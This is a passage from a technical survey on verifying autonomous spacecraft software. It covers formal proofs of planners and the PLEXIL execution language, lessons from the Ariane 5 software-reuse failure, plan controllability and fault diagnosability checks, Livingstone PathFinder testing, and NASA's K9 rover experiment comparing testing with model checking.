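None of them handles durations, overlapping activities or continuous resources. Even to model the toy rover's battery, an engineer would have to write a separate version of each action for each battery level at which it is allowed: ten for driving (five levels in two directions), eight for warming up the camera and six for taking a picture.

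*Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends verification to problems that involve time, but it verifies a checker for claims that no plan exists, not a planner. *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (2026) had language models write, for each domain, a program that solves every problem in it and a machine-checked proof of completeness. This worked in 12 of 13 benchmark domains. Each proof covers only one domain, so a mission with a new kind of domain would need a new proof.

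### The rules of an execution language

An executive needs different theorems because it follows a plan rather than searching for one. Engineers need to know exactly what each plan means and whether the executive will do the same thing every time. NASA developed the Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL) partly to make these questions easier to answer.

A PLEXIL plan is a tree of nodes, each with conditions that determine when it starts, ends, repeats or fails. All the nodes that are ready act at the same moment. If one node sets x to the value of y while another sets y to the value of x, the two variables swap values. If the nodes acted one after the other, both variables would end up with the same value.

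In *A Formal Analysis Framework for PLEXIL*, Dowek, Muñoz and Păsăreanu (2007) wrote 38 rules for how a single node can change, used them to define the behaviour of whole plans, and checked the development's 172 lemmas with the proof assistant PVS. The most useful theorem is determinism, which means that the same plan always produces the same result when given the same sequence of readings from the outside world. Engineers can therefore record the readings in flight and reproduce the behaviour exactly on the ground. They could not do this reliably with Remote Agent's executive, because its behaviour also depended on the timing of its threads.

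Some desirable properties do not hold in general. PLEXIL finishes responding to one external event before it processes the next, so a node that repeats forever can prevent the executive from ever processing another event. Dowek and colleagues considered versions of the language that cut such loops short, but these do not guarantee that each response ends in a stable state. They also proved that two plans with no variables in common don't interfere with each other when they run together, but only under an assumption about how the executive detects events, which an optimisation in NASA's executive did not obviously satisfy. The 2007 rules also left out some ways of reading sensors, such as at a fixed frequency.

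In *Rewriting Logic Semantics of a Plan Execution Language*, Dowek, Muñoz and Rocha (2010) produced a version of the rules that a computer could run. Developers can give the same plan to this version and to a real executive and compare the results. Running example plans exposed two faults in the rules themselves. In some plans, nodes that should have acted together took turns, and other plans went into unintended infinite loops. The PLEXIL team adopted corrections for both.

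Testing revealed further faults. In *Analysis and Testing of PLEXIL Plans*, Biatek, Whalen and colleagues (2014) translated plans into Java and automatically generated tests from them. They found that an if-then-else statement could leave a node unresponsive when its condition was "unknown", and that a missing transition let nodes run out of sequence. One of their tests also crashed NASA's reference executive. Their slides conclude that a formal treatment does not guarantee correctness.

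The if-then-else fault was in a part of the language that the formal rules did not cover. The PLEXIL Group's *PLEXIL Semantics* explains that the rules describe a core language and that a translator turns every other construct into that core. The missing transition was a fault in the core. Determinism didn't help with that fault, because a language that lacks a transition can still be deterministic and do the same wrong thing every time.

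All of these proofs are about the language. Proving that NASA's executive program follows the rules would be a separate and probably larger job.

### Why automatic tools struggle with plans

Automatic analysers, which would take less work than proofs like these, rarely work on existing engines, according to Brat and Jonsson. Conventional flight software is easier to analyse because it sets aside all its memory when it starts and mostly uses fixed-size arrays, whereas a planner stores its plans as lists and trees that grow during the search, with no fixed limit.

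An automatic tool handles large amounts of data by summarising it. For an array of battery readings, "every value is between 0 and 10" may be all the tool needs. A plan is much harder to summarise, because its correctness depends on how its parts are connected. If the summary leaves out the order of activities, the tool can't check that the camera warms up before taking the picture. Keeping the order means allowing for over 3.6 million possible orders of just ten activities, and other plans may have more activities.

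Brat and Jonsson conclude that engineers mostly use these tools for advanced testing. For example, a model checker can explore every order in which a planner's threads might run, but only for one input at a time, so someone still has to choose good inputs. They describe some progress, including an analysis that can track the order of items in lists that meet certain conditions.

A proof by induction avoids this problem. The soundness proof for forward search only has to deal with the planner adding one more action, so it covers plans of every length. But a person or an AI model has to find the right invariant, which is difficult for automatic analysers.

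### What survives a change of mission

Suppose a team has proved that its planner is sound and complete, and a new mission wants to use it. If the code and the meaning of the modelling language stay the same, the proof still holds for any domain model in that language. The new team also inherits the tools, the documentation and the list of known faults. But some changes can invalidate part of the evidence:

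| What changes | Soundness proof | Completeness proof | Evidence that it is fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain model only | Holds | Holds | Measure again |
| Heuristic that only changes the search order | Holds | Holds if the number of states is finite | Measure again |
| Heuristic that discards some states | Holds | Prove again | Measure again |
| Time limit | Holds | Holds only for a search with no time limit | Measure again |
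| New type of constraint | Prove again | Prove again | Measure again |
| User-supplied function | Holds if the function is correct | Holds if the function is correct and always finishes | Measure again |
| Compiler or processor | Holds for the source code only | Holds for the source code only | Measure again |

Remote Agent's planner often failed to find a plan in time after its mission profile changed, although its engine was working as designed. A proof of the engine's soundness would have remained true but would not have revealed the risk of these failures.

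User-supplied functions are easy to overlook because they are code that looks like part of the domain model. An engineer might write one to calculate how long a turn takes. The engine's designers have to assume that the function gives the right answer when they prove that a plan is valid, so each mission has to verify its own functions.

### From Remote Agent to the Mars rovers

EUROPA, a descendant of Remote Agent's planner, is a planning framework that NASA developed for use in many applications. According to Brat and Jonsson, it supports time, resources, alternative preconditions and conditional effects, and users can supply functions that implement any constraint. These features make it more attractive to reuse than any of the verified planners, but also much harder to prove correct.

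NASA used EUROPA, a constraint-based planning framework, in MAPGEN, a planning tool for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity. Staff on Earth used MAPGEN to plan each rover's activities for each Martian day. *MAPGEN*, by Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, describes how the tool combined EUROPA with an existing plan editor. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* reports that deploying the tool took several years and that it was still in daily use more than two years into the mission.

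On Deep Space 1, Remote Agent's executive acted on plans that no engineer had reviewed. MAPGEN instead assisted the staff who wrote the plans, as Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues explain in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, so people could notice a bad plan before it reached a rover. This probably made it easier to accept an engine without a proof that it was correct.

Remote Agent had already flown, but its successor, MAPGEN, still needed new checks, and there was no earlier proof of Remote Agent's planner to rely on. Brat and Jonsson write that mission managers were slow to accept MAPGEN and that validation was one of the critical obstacles. Careful testing eventually satisfied the mission's specific requirements, but they saw a clear need for a better process.

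NASA researchers then planned to verify a later version, EUROPA II, more thoroughly. Brat's *Software Verification for Space Applications* sets out the strategy for 2005. The researchers would use static analysis and symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols that stand for many inputs at once, to look for errors in how the engine handled its plans. They would use model checking to look for errors in its rules and in the domain model. NASA cancelled the project at the end of 2005.

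A new project that began in 2006 had one PLEXIL executive for many applications. By then, most of the verification work that Brat lists concerned the procedures the executive would run. The planner work aimed to check domain models and plans and to generate tests from flight rules, and no longer included analysing the planner's own code. So NASA reused the engine, but without the single proof that Pecheur had proposed for every mission to share.

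### When reused code meets a new rocket

The standard cautionary example of software reuse is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after launch in June 1996. The system that measured its motion ran software from Ariane 4. One instruction converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Engineers had worked out that the number would stay below this limit on Ariane 4, so they left the conversion unprotected. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so the number exceeded the limit and the conversion failed.

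The backup unit had failed in the same way a moment earlier, because it ran the same software. Pecheur points out that duplicate computers protect against worn or damaged hardware but not against design errors, which every copy shares. The official inquiry found that the faulty function served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, and that nobody had tested the unit with Ariane 5's trajectory.

A proof would not necessarily have prevented this. The statement "if the number is at most 32,767, the conversion succeeds" was true on both rockets, but on Ariane 5 the number exceeded 32,767. Somebody had to notice that the assumption about its size needed checking again.

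LeanPlan does this kind of check automatically. A heuristic's proof may depend on facts about the domain, such as that no two blocks rest directly on the same block. LeanPlan tests these assumptions before each search and does not use the heuristic if any fail. It rejected 3 of the 1,170 test problems. The checks also revealed an error in a published set of training problems, where a floor tile was both occupied by a robot and marked as clear. Rejecting a problem is much safer than planning with a false assumption that nobody notices, but a spacecraft would need another way to plan after a rejection.

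Under NPR 7150.2D, the 2022 edition of NASA's software engineering requirements, projects must verify and validate a reused component for its intended use, to the same level as a similar new component. This applies even if the component has flown successfully on another mission.

Aviation rules are more specific about what a team can reuse. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, a new compiler that produces different machine code can invalidate earlier test results. With a new processor, the team has to repeat the tests of how the software and hardware work together. The US Federal Aviation Administration's Advisory Circular 20-148 describes how a developer can reuse approved evidence for a software component on later projects. The developer must document the component's assumptions and limits, and each new user must show that they are met.

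### When a proof pays for itself

Whether a proof is worth its cost depends partly on how many missions share it. Take some invented numbers. Proving an engine correct costs 40 person-months. A mission that verifies an engine from scratch spends 10, while a mission that reuses the proved engine spends 3 on rechecking its assumptions, compiler and hardware. The total costs in person-months are then:

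| Missions | Verify from scratch each time | Prove once and recheck | Prove once, recheck, and spend 5 on changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 43 | 48 |
| 5 | 50 | 55 | 80 |
| 6 | 60 | 58 | 88 |
| 20 | 200 | 100 | 200 |

With no changes to the engine, reuse becomes cheaper from the sixth mission. If each mission also needs 5 person-months of new proof for its changes, the two approaches cost the same at the twentieth. In general, the break-even number of missions is

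proof cost / (fresh verification − recheck − changes)

which gives 40/7 ≈ 5.7 in the first case and 40/2 = 20 in the second. If the changes cost 7 or more per mission, reuse never pays. For comparison, Deep Space 1 and the two Mars rovers launched about five years apart.

These totals don't measure assurance. Ten person-months of testing would not provide the same assurance as a proof, so a team might choose the proof even if it takes more effort.

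The human effort needed to write proofs is also falling quickly. In Behnke and colleagues' work, an AI system called Aristotle wrote about a fifth of the 10,377 lines. It failed seven times to prove one property of a standard heuristic, then succeeded after a person outlined the argument. For LeanPlan, GPT-5.6 Sol took an average of 70 minutes and $17.30 per domain to write a heuristic and its proof without human help. With little human interaction, Claude Fable 5 wrote most of *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, an Isabelle proof about certificates that a plan is optimal.

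Suppose AI reduced the invented effort figures tenfold, to 4 person-months for the proof and 0.5 for each mission's changes. The break-even point would then be 4/6.5 ≈ 0.6 missions, so the first mission alone would save more work than the proof took. Reusing an old proof would also matter much less, because a team could redo the proof after every change.

No one has yet shown that this works for an engine as complex as EUROPA, with its durations, resources and user-supplied functions. People would still have to check that the definitions describe what they want. For example, an AI model could have correctly proved that PLEXIL was deterministic while the transition was still missing.

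## Why must the engine and the model also be verified together?

A mission can fail even if its planner is provably sound and its domain model matches the spacecraft exactly. A sound planner can still run out of time, as Remote Agent's sometimes did.

Diagnosis engines have time limits too. Livingstone stops searching after a set number of explanations, or when the remaining ones are too improbable, so it may never reach the right one. Lindsey and Pecheur's *Simulation-Based Verification of Autonomous Controllers via Livingstone PathFinder* (2004) calls a good model "a necessary but insufficient condition" for a suitable controller. The sensors may also give identical readings for two faults, or the executive may start an action later than planned.

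### A rover that starts late

Suppose the toy rover's rock falls into shadow at minute 40, so the picture must start by then. Driving there takes 25 minutes and warming up the camera takes 10. The planner schedules the drive for minute 0, the warm-up for minute 25 and the picture for minute 35, with 5 minutes to spare. But the executive waits 7 minutes for a status message before it starts the drive. The rover arrives at minute 32 and the camera is warm at minute 42, 2 minutes after the rock falls into shadow. The rover misses the picture even though the plan was valid and every duration in the domain model was right.

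Durations also vary. If the drive takes 20 to 35 minutes, depending on the ground, the camera may not be warm until minute 45, even if the executive starts every activity on time. A better plan starts the warm-up at minute 20, whether or not the rover has arrived. If the camera stays warm for 15 minutes, it is ready from minute 30 to minute 45.

| Drive starts at | Drive takes | Picture, if the warm-up starts on arrival | Picture, if the warm-up starts at minute 20 |
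|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 35 | 30 |
| 7 | 25 | 42 (too late) | 32 |
| 0 | 35 | 45 (too late) | 35 |
| 5 | 35 | 50 (too late) | 40 |

A plan is controllable if the executive can carry it out however long the activities outside its control take. If the drive starts on time, the plan with the early warm-up is controllable and the other is not.

The executive also has to make each decision without knowing the future. Suppose the camera stayed warm for only 5 minutes, and a mission rule required the picture within 5 minutes of arrival. For any given drive, starting the warm-up 10 minutes before arrival would work, but the executive doesn't know when the rover will arrive. To be ready after a 20-minute drive, it must start the warm-up by minute 15. The camera will then be cold again by minute 30, and the drive may last until minute 35. A second warm-up would leave 4 units of battery, and the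 picture needs 5.

Planning researchers call such a plan weakly controllable, because a schedule exists for every outcome. The rover needs a dynamically controllable plan, meaning one in which the executive can choose correctly as events unfold.

### Checking flexible plans with clocks

A flexible plan gives ranges of times instead of exact ones. Engineers can check its controllability by treating execution as a game between the executive and nature. They model the game as a timed game automaton, a state machine with clocks in which each move belongs to one player. Here the executive decides when to start the drive, the warm-up and the picture, and nature ends the drive at any moment between 20 and 35 minutes after it starts. A tool such as UPPAAL-TIGA searches for a strategy that reaches the goal whatever nature does. If it finds one, the plan is dynamically controllable and the executive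 can follow the strategy.

*Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (Cesta, Finzi and colleagues, 2010) uses ordinary timed automata to check MrSPOCK, a planner for the European Space Agency's Mars Express orbiter. Each part of the plan has its own automaton and clock, and an observer automaton moves to a failure state if the parts break a rule between them. One such rule is that science observations, which last 36 to 68 minutes, must take place around the orbit's closest point to Mars. The paper treats controllability as an additional check, because a valid plan can still be brittle when an executive carries it out.

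MrSPOCK also shows why checking only the domain model can be inadequate. Maintenance periods had to be two to five orbits apart, but this rule was in the specialised solver's code, not the domain model. A model checker given only the domain model could not have verified this rule, so Cesta and colleagues also checked the solver's finished plans.

### When two faults look the same

Suppose the rover is at the rock, the executive sends the warm-up command, and the camera's thermometer still reads cold. Either the heater or the thermometer has failed. If the heater failed, the rover should give up the picture, but if the thermometer failed, it should take the picture anyway. If the thermometer is the only sensor, no diagnosis engine can tell which one failed.

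A battery reading would help, because a working heater brings the battery down to 5 units, while a heater with a broken circuit draws no power and leaves it at 6.

| Fault | Thermometer | Battery | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater circuit broken | cold | 6 | Give up the picture |
| Thermometer stuck | cold | 5 | Take the picture |

Diagnosability is the question of whether an ideal diagnosis program, given the available sensors, could always infer what it needs to know. Cimatti, Pecheur and Cavada (2003), in *Formal Verification of Diagnosability via Symbolic Model Checking*, turn it into a model-checking problem. They look for a critical pair, meaning two runs with the same commands and the same sensor readings that end in situations the program must tell apart. To find one, they make two copies of the model, force the copies to agree on every command and reading, and check a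 property such as

always ¬(heater broken in copy 1 ∧ thermometer broken in copy 2)

Any counterexample is a critical pair. If the original has n states, the pair of copies can have as many as n², which is too many to visit one by one when the model is large. But Pecheur reports that a symbolic checker based on a SAT solver analysed large Livingstone models of space vehicles within seconds.

Diagnosis is rarely possible under all conditions. For example, a valve that is stuck closed looks like a healthy closed valve until somebody tries to open it. Engineers therefore specify a context, the conditions under which diagnosis should be possible, such as "after an open command". They have to choose it carefully, because if the context excludes a difficult case, the check will miss any critical pair in that case.

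Timing can distinguish faults that are otherwise identical. *A State Class Construction for Computing the Intersection of Time Petri Nets Languages* (2019) gives an example in which signal b follows signal a whether or not a fault has occurred, but the time at which b arrives always shows whether one has. An engineer using a model without durations would wrongly conclude that the system needs another sensor.

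Other researchers have expressed the same question in terms of knowledge. A program "knows" that the heater is broken if the heater is broken in every situation consistent with its observations so far. Raimondi, Pecheur and Lomuscio tried this on Livingstone models in *Applications of model checking for multi-agent systems* (2005). In *Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle* (2011), Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues checked whether Autosub6000, a deep-ocean exploration vehicle, could diagnose its own faults.

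A critical pair often calls for new hardware, so the check is most useful while engineers can still add a sensor.

### Running the real engine through many branches

Livingstone might fail to diagnose some faults even if an ideal program could diagnose them all. Livingstone PathFinder, a tool from NASA Ames, tests the actual engine. Lindsey and Pecheur call the method simulation-based verification, and it is also known as analytic testing. It runs the real program, as ordinary testing does, but uses a search algorithm to choose what happens next, as model checking does.

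The tool connects Livingstone to a simulated spacecraft and repeats this cycle:

1. Save the current state of both programs.
2. Take a command or a fault from a script and apply it to the simulator.
3. Pass commands on to Livingstone, but not faults, which it has to infer.
4. Give Livingstone the new sensor readings and ask for its list of candidates, the sets of faults that could explain them.
5. Compare the candidates with the faults in the simulator, and report the whole sequence of events if they disagree.

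The tool then restores a saved state and tries a different branch. A short script can describe many runs. One example script switches a circuit breaker on, off and on again, with one of three faults occurring at some point. The fault can occur at four points (before, between or after the three commands), which gives 4 × 3 = 12 runs. The tool doesn't repeat the steps that several runs share. In principle the same method can control the order in which threads run, but Livingstone PathFinder's scripts vary only commands and faults.

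Unlike SPIN, the tool doesn't detect when two branches have reached the same state. Livingstone stores earlier steps as well as the present one, so Lindsey and Pecheur expected that two branches would rarely reach exactly the same state.

Trials of the tool used a Livingstone model of the propulsion feed system in the X-34, a prototype space vehicle. The model had 535 components and about 10⁵⁵ states. One script combined 30 cases based on the project's own tests, and another combined commands and faults more freely.

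They also needed to define what counts as a wrong diagnosis. The matching test requires at least one candidate diagnosis to agree exactly with the simulator. The subsumption test requires only that at least one candidate contain no faults that are absent from the simulator.

| Script | States visited | Matching errors | Of these, not trivial | Subsumption errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project's 30 cases | 89 | 27 | 4 | 0 |
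| Free combinations | 10,216 | 9,621 | 137 | 5 |

Most of the 9,621 matching errors were faults with no visible effect yet, such as a stuck valve that nobody had tried to move. An engineer could not read that many reports. The subsumption test reduced them to five, all worth investigating, but it left 132 of the 137 non-trivial matching errors unreported. It also can't detect a missed fault. An engine that always answered "nothing is wrong" would pass, because that answer contains no false faults.

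The search order greatly affected how long it took to find an error. A depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another, took almost three hours and 8,648 states to find its first subsumption error, 16 steps into a run. A breadth-first search, which tries the shortest runs first, found an error at the third step after 154 states, in under four minutes. Lindsey and Pecheur also tried searching states with few candidates first, reasoning that the right one was more likely to be missing there. That search also needed 154 states, so it was no better than breadth-first search for this error.

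### A mistuned model and a corrupted engine

One of the five subsumption errors involved a valve that feeds pressurised helium into a propellant tank. The valve received a command to close but stuck open. Livingstone detected a problem, but each of its candidate diagnoses was either a fault in the switch that reports the valve's position or an unknown fault. None of them included the stuck valve.

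The remedy was to adjust the model's ranks, the whole numbers that represent how unlikely each failure is. The ranks are part of the domain model, but a bad rank causes errors only when the engine uses it, because the engine considers likely faults first and stops at a limit. Translating the model to SMV could not have exposed this error, because SMV checks what the hardware can do and does not produce diagnoses.

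The tool also found a bug in an earlier version of the engine. In one test, a valve on a liquid-oxygen line stuck open just after its position switch had failed, and none of Livingstone's candidate diagnoses matched the two faults. Lindsey and Pecheur got a different list of candidates when they ran the same events without saving and restoring states. Livingstone had not been rebuilding its network of constraints properly after restoring a saved state, and its developers fixed this in a new release. The tool was unusually likely to trigger the bug because it restores states constantly, and the bug would have been harmless in a mission that never restored one. But the list from the uninterrupted run didn't include the correct pair of faults either, so the engine had difficulty with this case even without the bug.

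The simulator in these experiments was a second copy of Livingstone, working from the same model. This took little effort, and any disagreement had to come from the engine, its settings or the limits of the sensors. But the simulated X-34 behaved exactly as the model predicted, so the experiments could not reveal any mismatch between the model and the real vehicle. Lindsey and Pecheur were studying how to connect an independent simulator from NASA's Johnson Space Center. They warned that more realistic simulators tend to be slower and may be unable to save and restore their state.

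### Executives that reason about failure

In *Automated Verification of Model-based Programs Under Uncertainty*, Mahtab (2004) applied a similar idea to Titan, an MIT executive that diagnoses faults and plans its own recoveries. She ran the real executive because its approximations are hard to describe formally and any change to them would make the description obsolete.

Her tool looks for the most likely ways in which a program can fail to reach its goal within a given time. In one such run, from a scenario about entering the atmosphere of Mars, the spacecraft's engine starts to heat up and then fails. The managers of Deep Space 1 could have used this kind of ranking when they had to decide whether Remote Agent's deadlock would recur. But the ranking depends on how accurate the model's failure probabilities are. The search also keeps only a limited number of runs at each step, so it might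 discard one that would later have been among the most likely failures.

AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) is a model checker for agent programs, which are written in terms of beliefs, goals and plans. It uses a later version of Java PathFinder that runs Java on a special virtual machine, which can back up and try other branches, instead of translating it into Promela as before. AJPF runs the agent language's interpreter on this machine, with the agent's program inside it. An engineer therefore doesn't have to write a separate model of the agent, and a counterexample is something the real program can do. Checking is slower this way because each step of the agent takes many steps of the interpreter.

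*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) describes an agent that controls a satellite flying in formation. The satellite has thrusters along three axes, each with two fuel lines. If the pressure in one line drops, the agent should switch to the other. A separate program calculates the satellite's path, and in simulation a "gremlin" agent breaks hardware at chosen moments. A suitable property for AJPF would be

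always (agent believes line 1 has burst → eventually agent selects line 2)

To check the property, an engineer replaces the sensors with a source that can supply any combination of inputs. The result covers the agent's decisions for all these inputs but doesn't show whether its beliefs are true. If the pressure sensor fails and the agent never learns of the leak, the agent satisfies the property but still loses its fuel.

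### Assumptions between the planner and the executive

Running everything together limits how many states a search can reach. Assume-guarantee reasoning keeps the parts separate and makes their dependence on each other explicit. Brat, Denney and colleagues (2006), in *A Robust Compositional Architecture for Autonomous Systems*, describe the basic rule. To prove that components X and Y together satisfy a property P, find an assumption A such that

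- X satisfies A
- Y satisfies P whenever A holds

If X and Y have 1,000 states each, the combined system can have a million. Checking them separately involves about 2,000 states, plus any the assumption adds.

In the late rover example, let X be the executive, Y the planner, and P the requirement that the picture starts by minute 40. Let A be "the executive starts every action at most 2 minutes after it is due". In the plan with the early warm-up, the drive starts by minute 2 and ends by minute 37, when the camera has been warm for at least 5 minutes. The picture then starts by minute 39, so P holds. If each action could start up to 3 minutes late, the picture might start at minute 41.

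If each action can start up to d minutes late, the picture starts by minute 35 + 2d, so the plan works for any d up to 2.5. "At most 2.5 minutes late" is therefore the weakest sufficient assumption of this form. Brat and colleagues describe techniques for automatically generating the weakest assumption, or a stronger one that is easier to find. The stronger one is useful only if the executive can meet it.

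The rule requires one component to satisfy the condition the other depends on, without help from that other component. Suppose the executive is punctual only when a plan has fewer than ten activities running at once. The planner then has to guarantee that limit without assuming the executive is punctual, or the argument is circular. Engineers can sometimes break such a circle by proving that each guarantee holds at one step if both held at the previous step.

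Brat and colleagues applied this approach to an architecture made up of the EUROPA planner, the PLEXIL executive and CLARAty, a software library for controlling robots. They intended to validate the core of each part once, then check only the domain model, the new robot components and the overall properties for each application. While the robot runs, the executive monitors whether the plan's assumptions still hold and can call the planner if they don't. By 2006 the team had adapted the software to a simulated rover. They had tried compositional verification on models of spacecraft docking, where small assumptions made the checks very fast, but had not yet tried it on the whole architecture.

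Unstated assumptions are dangerous. The Remote Agent team's tests relied on a limit on turn times that the team never stated. If the team had written it down, someone could have checked whether the turns stayed within it.

### One model for every task

Planners, executives and diagnosis programs often have separate models of the same spacecraft, written in different languages, and these can contradict each other. Williams and Nayak's *A model based approach to reactive self configuring systems* describes how Livingstone avoided this by using one model and one engine for all its own tasks. Remote Agent's planner still had its own model, however.

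The European Autonomous Reasoning Engine, described in *A Comprehensive Approach to On-Board Autonomy Verification and Validation* (Bozzano, Cimatti and Roveri, 2009), went further by using a single formal model to generate plans, validate them, monitor their execution and diagnose faults. The model covers discrete facts, such as whether a camera is on. The engine uses separate functions to estimate continuous quantities, such as power and data, when it validates a plan or monitors its execution.

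The Italian research institute FBK and Thales Alenia Space developed the engine for the European Space Agency between April 2007 and October 2009. They tried it on two case studies based on real projects, a planetary rover and an orbiting spacecraft. They measured its reliability, availability and performance on a desktop computer and on a spacecraft simulator. According to FBK's *OMC-ARE* project page, the engine also ran on a LEON processor, a type built for spacecraft. Bozzano, Cimatti and Roveri later added a third case study. None of these trials was a flight, but they show that the approach can run on flight-like hardware.

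A shared model removes contradictions between the parts, but it could also let one error pass several checks. Suppose the toy rover's model gives 4 units for a drive that uses 5. The planner will produce a plan that breaks the reserve, and the validator will approve it because it uses the same wrong number.

The monitor is more likely to catch the error, because it compares the model's predictions with readings from the real battery. The model predicts 6 units after the drive, and the sensor reads 5. But the diagnosis program then searches for a fault that the model includes, and an error in the model itself isn't one of them. The program may report a leaking battery or a bad sensor instead. If the rover had no battery sensor, nothing on board would detect the error.

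Separate models would miss this error if they used the same figure from the same document. The Remote Agent team took a precaution that required less work, writing a small set of requirements independently of the domain model. Another option is an independent simulator. In a later project for the European Space Agency, which ran from May 2022 to April 2023, FBK set out to generate scenarios from a model, run them in an existing system-level simulator, and check the resulting behaviour. Such a test can reveal differences between the model and the simulator, such as in how far a battery drains.

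### Separate or joint verification?

The propellant plant and the X-34 can be roughly compared because both had Livingstone models with about 10⁵⁵ states. According to Pecheur, an enhanced version of SMV could process the plant's entire model in minutes. Livingstone PathFinder visited 10,216 states of the X-34 testbed in a little over three hours. The states aren't equivalent, because a testbed state includes the engine's memory. The computers may also have differed, but the gap is far too wide for faster hardware to close.

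| Approach | Realism | States covered | Main cost | What to repeat after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the domain model alone | No engine, no hardware | Often all of them | Choosing properties and explaining counterexamples | The check, if the model changes |
| Prove the engine alone | Real engine code, if the proof covers it | All inputs, for the properties proved | Writing the proof | The affected proofs, if the engine changes |
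| Run engine and model together | Real engine, simulated hardware | A small selection | Building the testbed and sorting reports | The search, if either part changes |
| Join separate checks by assumptions | Usually models of the parts | All states of each part | Finding assumptions that hold | The changed part, and others if its guarantee changes |

Joint runs are therefore a poor way to look for errors that a model checker can find in the model alone, such as inconsistent guards or modes the system can never enter. They are worth the effort for errors that depend on the engine's shortcuts, like the misjudged helium valve. Critical pairs are worth removing first, because otherwise the tool will keep reporting wrong diagnoses that no change to the engine could correct.

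Repeating a joint search is less of a burden than it looks, although the last column of the table favours separate checks. After specialists adjusted the X-34's failure ranks, every earlier diagnosis was open to question, because a change that helps Livingstone find one fault can push another past its limit. Rerunning the larger script would take one computer an afternoon, whereas each cycle of Remote Agent's planner tests took people weeks.

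## How do formal methods and testing compare on the same software?

The Remote Agent studies don't compare testing and model checking fairly, because the testers had to check all of Remote Agent, while the model-checking group studied only a small part of the executive. A fairer comparison would give both teams the same program and the same number of hours.

NASA's Ames Research Center ran a controlled experiment comparing formal tools with testing on the executive of K9, an experimental Mars rover. In *Experimental Evaluation of Verification and Validation Tools on Martian Rover Software* (2004), Brat, Giannakopoulou and colleagues believed it was the first such experiment on a program of realistic size.

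### The K9 experiment

K9's executive carries out plans made up of tasks, such as drives, and blocks that group tasks. Each task or block can have conditions on when it may start, what must stay true while it runs, and when it must end. In one example, the rover makes two drives. The first must end within 20 seconds of starting. The second must start within 10 seconds of the end of the first and take between 1 and 30 seconds. A flag tells the executive to attempt the second drive even if the first fails. The executive is correct if it follows such rules for every plan. It uses several threads to handle timing, hardware commands and changes in the rover's state.

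The original program had about 35,000 lines of C++, of which 9,600 did the core work. The tools could analyse only Java or C, so the experimenters translated selected parts into 7,300 lines of Java and 4,500 lines of C, and replaced some components with simple stand-ins.

Eight people formed four teams of two:

- **Testing:** two experienced software engineers wrote plans, ran them and examined the results.
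- **Runtime analysis:** this team also ran plans, but with two tools that analysed each run. JPaX looks for possible deadlocks and data races, and DBRover checks temporal formulas.
- **Model checking:** this team used Java PathFinder, which explores the different orders in which a Java program's threads can run.
- **Static analysis:** this team used PolySpace Verifier, a commercial tool, on the C version.

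After three days of training, each team received three successive versions of the program, as if the developers were sending out new releases, and had 16 hours to work on each. Participants reported hourly how they had spent their time. They reported each suspected bug immediately, and again once they had decided whether it was real.

The experimenters planted bugs that K9's developers had recorded and fixed earlier. They chose twelve, but used one for training, and another turned out to be in code that could never run. That left four deadlocks, one data race and five errors in carrying out plans. (A data race occurs when several threads use a variable at the same time and at least one of them changes it.) The teams also found 18 bugs that the experimenters had not known about, although some may be different symptoms of the same bug.

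The static-analysis team's results are not comparable with the others. The bugs in the developers' records were unsuitable for PolySpace, so the team looked for different bugs in a different version of the code.

### What the teams found

The other three teams can be compared on the planted bugs. Brat and colleagues discuss three of the four deadlocks individually:

| Planted bug | Testing | Runtime analysis | Model checking |
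|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock 3 (simple) | Found early | Found early | Found early |
| Deadlock 1 (subtle, only in version 2) | Missed | Found early in version 2 | Found early in version 2 |
| Deadlock 2 (the most complex, only in version 3) | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Data race (in every version) | Missed | Found in every version | Found in version 3 |
| Five plan errors | Missed at least two | Best of the three | Better than testing, but found few early on |

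Testing missed at least half of the ten planted bugs. Brat and colleagues had expected it to do badly on deadlocks and races, but were somewhat surprised that model checking beat it in every category.

The testing team reported two false alarms and the runtime-analysis team one, all because the teams had misunderstood how the executive was supposed to behave. The model-checking team reported more, but the number fell with each new version as the team learned the code and improved its simplifications.

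On the 18 unknown bugs, however, model checking did worse than testing and runtime analysis. It found only two, and another team also found each of those. Testing and runtime analysis each found many, and mostly different ones. Brat and colleagues left all 18 out of their conclusions because they could not tell how many separate faults the reports described. That is reasonable, but it removes the evidence most favourable to testing. Even if the 18 bugs were only nine separate faults, model checking would have found fewer than a quarter of them.

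### Finding a deadlock that didn't happen

The runtime-analysis team usually ran JPaX as soon as a new version arrived. JPaX can detect a possible deadlock in a run that finishes normally, because it records the order in which threads take locks. Suppose one of the toy rover's threads locks the battery and then the camera, while another locks the camera and then the battery. If the first thread finishes before the other starts, there is no deadlock. In another run, each thread might take its first lock and then wait forever for the lock the other holds. JPaX draws an arrow from battery to camera for one thread and from camera to battery for the other, and reports the cycle.

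It finds possible data races by keeping track of which locks protect each variable. Suppose two threads use the battery reading three times:

| Use of the reading | Locks held at the time | Locks held every time so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A and B |
| 2 | B | B |
| 3 | A | None |

After the third use, no single lock has protected the reading every time, so JPaX reports a possible race, even if the uses were minutes apart.

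JPaX needs no properties or models from the user, and it produced no false alarms in the experiment. But its deadlock check covers only locks, so it missed deadlock 2, in which a thread waits for a signal. Remote Agent's deadlock also involved missed signals, so JPaX would probably not have detected it either.

### Where the hours went

The model-checking team lost several hours because of how its model handled time. Java PathFinder can't try every possible clock reading, so the experimenters had supplied a simplification in which any check involving time could come out either way. For example, a deadline could pass before the task had started. The simplification allowed everything that can really happen, but also much that can't.

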